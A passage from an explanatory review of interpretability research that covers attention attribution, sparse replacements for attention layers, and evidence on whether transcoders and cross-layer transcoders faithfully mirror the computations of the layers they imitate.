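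In the multiple-choice example, the heads appeared to favor correct answers in general, especially when the context called for choosing an option. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and, in some runs, added them to option A or C. They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

The third test used the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", or "No" if the prompt said "red" instead. In both graphs, strong edges led from features on "banana" to features for whether the statement is true, but the features on "banana" did not explain why the answers differed. The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads did so when they did not. A graph that sums over heads would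 not show this distinction.

To test the explanation, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the input that determines where these heads attend from the color. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the prompt, as they had expected it to. The same heads also seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

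All three tests changed the original model's attention, but they cover only a handful of prompts, so it is unclear how often the method works.

### What the scores leave out

A QK attribution explains an attention score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If the other token's score in the made-up example rose from 1 to 3, the weight on "Sally" would fall from 0.88 to 0.5, even though the score of "Sally" and its list of feature pairs would not change. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to inspect them manually to learn what kept a head from attending elsewhere.

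Feature pairs alone also don't capture the effect of token position in the many models that use rotary positional embeddings. These embeddings adjust the query-key calculation according to the tokens' positions instead of adding position information to the residual stream. This effect probably matters for induction, since in a prompt with several titles and names, each name must attend to the right title. Kamath and colleagues left it to later work.

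Error nodes also remain. In the multiple-choice example, the "correct answer" features seemed to draw on features for 1945 and for the end of World War II. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace any further how the model had recognized 1945 as the correct answer.

### Replacing the attention layers

Attention layers could also have sparse replacements, as MLP layers do. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report several preliminary attempts at Anthropic. They first trained a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate an attention layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the training problems were hard to solve.

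They had more success with multi-token transcoders, one of the options that Kamath and colleagues later tried. Each feature has an encoder at the source token and a decoder at the destination token, connected by a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that the model spreads single attention behaviors over several heads, so explaining one head at a time can be misleading. However, these transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model and don't explain them.

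To explain attention patterns, Jermyn and colleagues tried learning matched pairs of query and key features whose interactions would reproduce each head's attention. In the simplest version, where each feature reads a single direction, they struggled to bring the normalized error down to about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that a modest number of such simple pairs can't reproduce real attention patterns.

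The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed another replacement, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes it as thousands of attention heads that each write along a single direction, with few active at once. The team found cleaner versions of known behaviors such as induction, as well as a family of heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B.

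OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, which replace both attention and MLP layers. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that users of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, could generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. Attention units appear as separate nodes, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Neither this announcement nor Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* gives a reconstruction error. That error matters because replacing attention adds a second approximation at every layer, which is why Kamath and colleagues abandoned similar replacements.

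### Training a model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They gave every pair of tokens in each attention head a gate that can block information from passing between them, then trained the model to open as few gates as possible while holding its prediction loss at or below a set target.

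In GPT-2, the share of open connections fell to 0.22%, so in any one head most tokens attend to nothing. The target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 0.44% of connections stayed open, and the target loss was 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets.

The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. They measured how much each head contributed to an edge by blocking the head and recalculating the edge. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (connections between two tokens in one head) and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. Analyzing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. They did not repeat this on OLMo-7B because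 training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have cost too much.

One of the graphs was for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", where features for "large" connect directly to the output "small". Five heads accounted for 80% of this connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could check what drove each one, and they found that features for "opposite" and "large" mainly determined the keys. In a case study by Kamath and colleagues, features for "opposite" also helped direct attention when Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of the French word "petit".

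However, the simpler circuit belongs to the retrained model. Training changed GPT-2's weights as well as closing gates, so the original model may not have relied on the same few connections, even though the two models have a similar loss. The method is therefore most useful to developers willing to deploy the sparse model.

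## Whether a transcoder computes in the same way as the MLP

A transcoder is trained to match an MLP layer's output using few active features, but it isn't required to compute that output in the same way as the layer. If several mechanisms give the same outputs, the transcoder may learn a different one from the layer's, and a circuit traced through it will then misdescribe the model. Experiments suggest that this happens to some extent in single-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the model takes.

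### Same outputs, different mechanisms

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used. Similarly, a transcoder models a layer's computation, but it can learn a wrong mechanism that matches the layer on ordinary text and behaves differently on unusual inputs. SAEs mostly avoid this problem because they don't model the computation.

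Olah also gives a reason to expect the damage to be limited. Each transcoder has to reproduce the true output of a single layer with only one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same list in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But a small example shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within that one step.

### The absolute-value model

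Olah's example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same two features per number. Olah then repeated one input, $p$, which has ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a "datapoint feature" that fires on $p$ and writes $p$, although the original layer does not treat $p$ specially.

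The transcoder learns this feature because of the sparsity penalty. The layer's own mechanism needs three active features on $p$, and the datapoint feature replaces all three. Olah found that whether a transcoder learns such a feature depends on how often the input repeats multiplied by how heavily training penalizes active features.

An example with only the first three numbers, so that $p = (1, 1, 1)$, shows what goes wrong when the only active feature is $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p^{\top}x - 2)$. At (1, 1, 1), its activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. At (0.7, 1, 1), the activation is 0.7, so lowering one input has lowered all three outputs, giving (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) instead of (0.7, 1, 1).

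An attribution graph for $p$ would have the same flaw. It would show all three inputs contributing to every output, although each output of the real layer depends on only one input. The transcoder's output on $p$ is exact, so the error node would be zero and would not reveal the flaw.

### Comparing Jacobians

The mistake is visible in the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. At (1, 1, 1) the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder are

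$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Researchers compare Jacobians by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine similarity. In this example the similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) \approx 0.58$, even though the outputs are identical.

Olah proposes "Jacobian matching", which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

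$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

In the example this penalty is 6, one for each wrong entry. Calculating full Jacobians for a real layer would take a huge amount of computation, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by random vectors and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

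A transcoder can also reduce the penalty without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty based on the size of activations. But it still contributes large derivatives, which can help the transcoder match the layer's Jacobian. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features reduces the benefit of using such features.

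Even a faithful transcoder perhaps shouldn't match the MLP's Jacobian perfectly, because of superposition. Suppose ten neurons together represent one concept, and each also helps represent other concepts. When the concept is present, Olah expects the layer to respond strongly to changes in one direction and weakly to changes in nine others. The weak responses are side effects of sharing neurons, so a good transcoder would leave them out and score below 1 on the Jacobian match.

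### Larger transcoders and the limit on rank

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured Jacobian similarity on the 18-layer research model used in *Circuit Tracing*. They found that the similarity got worse as transcoders got larger.

One limit on similarity comes from the number of active features. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each of them:

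$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \bigl(f_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}\bigr)^{\top}$$

Each term has rank 1, so it responds to changes in only one input direction. With $K$ active features, the transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most $K$. In the toy example, the datapoint feature gives a Jacobian of rank 1, while the layer's has rank 3. In a real model, about 50 active features may replace a layer whose input has 2,560 dimensions.

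The rank limit doesn't explain why larger transcoders do worse, since it depends on how many features are active, not on how many the transcoder has. Perhaps larger transcoders have more room for narrow features that resemble datapoint features, though Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

Their alternative to a transcoder is a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

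Here $e_t$ and $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, $\phi$ is a nonlinearity, and $U_t V_t$ is a matrix that the transform applies to the input. In the best version, each matrix had a rank between 32 and 512, so a few active transforms could respond to input changes in many directions. With the same number of active units, the mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders. They also had lower reconstruction error on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the smallest mixtures beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

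The mixtures are harder to use in circuits, though. A transform has no fixed output direction, so it can't be a node in an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues instead attach transforms to the edges between SAE features, which makes the graphs more unwieldy. Some of the transforms are also hard to interpret.

Addition illustrates what transcoders miss. In one study, transcoders represented it with a lookup table, in which one feature might respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Covering every ordered pair of final digits this way would take 100 features. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers in a geometric structure, so that a simple transformation can add any pair. If so, the lookup table gives the right answers but doesn't capture the rule that connects them.

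### Features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares 13 open transcoders with the layers they imitate. Many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that both closely match the same neuron's. These "neuron features" are a minority of each transcoder's features, but in the later layers of many models they account for around half of all feature activations.

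The neuron features also account for nearly all of the Jacobian similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. The rank limit only partly explains why the transcoder's similarity is low. When the researchers kept only as many of the layer's most active neurons as the transcoder had active features, the similarity in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's.

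A second test used pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature that appears in both is more likely to reflect something in the layer. A feature counted as stable if the other transcoder had one with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors.

| Total features | Stable features | Stable features that copy a neuron | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
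| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

In most of these transcoders, the majority of stable features were copies of neurons. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable features.

However, this result depends on the type of transcoder. The transcoders in the table keep a fixed number of the strongest features. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable features were not copies of neurons. The researchers don't know what those features represent. The training recipe may also explain some of the instability, since many features in the fixed-number transcoders barely moved from their random starting values.

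Addition is a more direct test of what neuron features do. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and disabling them cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write in the same directions as these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut accuracy to 30.6%. Most were neuron features that responded to pairs of numbers in much the same repeating patterns as the neurons. The transcoder therefore seems to have kept much of the layer's method for addition.

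The other 24 features resembled the neurons less closely. Removing them alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers consider them artifacts of training. But removing only the 63 closer copies left accuracy at 75.2%, while removing the 24 as well left it at 30.6%. The 24 may therefore matter in combination with the others.

### Using the neurons themselves

If the most faithful features are copies of neurons, researchers might do better to use the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this by keeping only the most active neurons on each token and passing their combined output through a trained linear map. The KL divergence between the original and altered models' output probabilities was lower with the neurons than with transcoders, but the reconstruction error was much higher.

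The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn reduces the error without affecting the model's behavior. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained with a penalty on this divergence, and the researchers don't report tuning the transcoders the same way.

Circuits can also be built from neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. The circuits were about as small as ones built from SAE features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the activations of its neurons. Using the output coordinates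 made the circuits about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues also reproduced a well-known result from cross-layer transcoders, in which a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas appears to work out "Texas" before answering "Austin". They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear meanings, including a small "Texas" group. When they suppressed this group, the model named the capitals of other states.

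Neuron circuits have no reconstruction error, since the neurons are part of the model. But they still hold attention patterns fixed and contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs in their quantitative tests, so the results don't show how the sizes of neuron circuits and transcoder circuits compare.

### Evidence in favor of transcoders

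Transcoders can represent concepts that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and for none with neurons. The percentage varied greatly with training, though. On a Qwen model, it was 21.7% for one kind of transcoder and 2.6% for another.

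A transcoder feature that doesn't copy one neuron may still describe the layer well by combining several. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons fired in one layer, but none was specific to red. One also fired on "transparent", another on color words in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "teddy". A transcoder feature, by contrast, fired only on "red". A combination of four neurons matched its decoder vector with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the closest single neuron. The researchers are unsure how far the original model really represents concepts like this one or the word pairs.

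Better evidence would come from a model whose true units are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on a token, so each neuron tends to specialize. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE of the same size and sparsity on one layer and looked for the closest match to each true neuron.

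The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the vectors that the true neurons write, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. The transcoder still scored clearly higher when the researchers changed the sparsity level and the method of choosing active features. They suggest that the SAE can describe the outputs in any convenient way, while the transcoder also has to learn which inputs produce them.

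This supports using transcoders over SAEs, but it doesn't show that transcoders are faithful. The layer had the same form as the transcoder, so the transcoder could have copied it exactly. Its average match was only 0.709, although its reconstruction error was only about 1%. Recovery may well be worse in ordinary models, whose neurons are less sparse.

### How cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Olah's argument that each transcoder imitates just one step is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write to several layers. Lange and colleagues (2026) showed the consequences in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a hand-built two-layer model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ.

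The first layer has four neurons, which check for the ways in which the pairs can differ:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1) \end{aligned}$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i = 1$. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only $e$ is 1, so $i = 0$.

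Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers at once. A circuit traced through this transcoder would connect $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ directly to $i$. In the real model, $i$ depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model kept both steps.

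The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a new feature activates there. The usual penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, its penalty is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times that of writing to one, while four separate features would have four times the penalty. Lange and colleagues suggested adding up the lengths of each layer's decoder vectors instead. One researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

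### Signs of skipped steps in language models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. This fits the shortcut explanation, but cross-layer transcoders are also supposed to move some features earlier, as with the chain of Copenhagen features. We can't tell from the imbalance alone whether the cross-layer transcoders merged repeated features or skipped real steps.

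A case study gives more specific evidence by examining how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the MIT software license, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, the prediction came from two groups of features, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs. The verb features also fired on other lists of verbs, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The verb features had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up.

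In the cross-layer transcoder, the researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. Its graph linked features from the first two layers almost directly to "sell", which suggests that the model had simply memorized the text. The per-layer graph suggests that the model relied heavily on general grammar and, to a lesser extent, on memorization.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account might be right, since the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The suppression experiment shows that the verb features can affect the model's answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally computes "sell" this way.

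In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer links are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the computations of several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

One critic of the Boolean example argued that unfaithfulness matters only if the transcoder makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that two mechanisms can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as when one program multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. The difference would matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model reasons through a problem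 or recalls the answer. It also affects predictions about interventions. In the Boolean model, the transcoder's circuit implies that blocking the first layer's output from reaching the second would leave $i$ unchanged, but it would actually make $i$ zero on every input.
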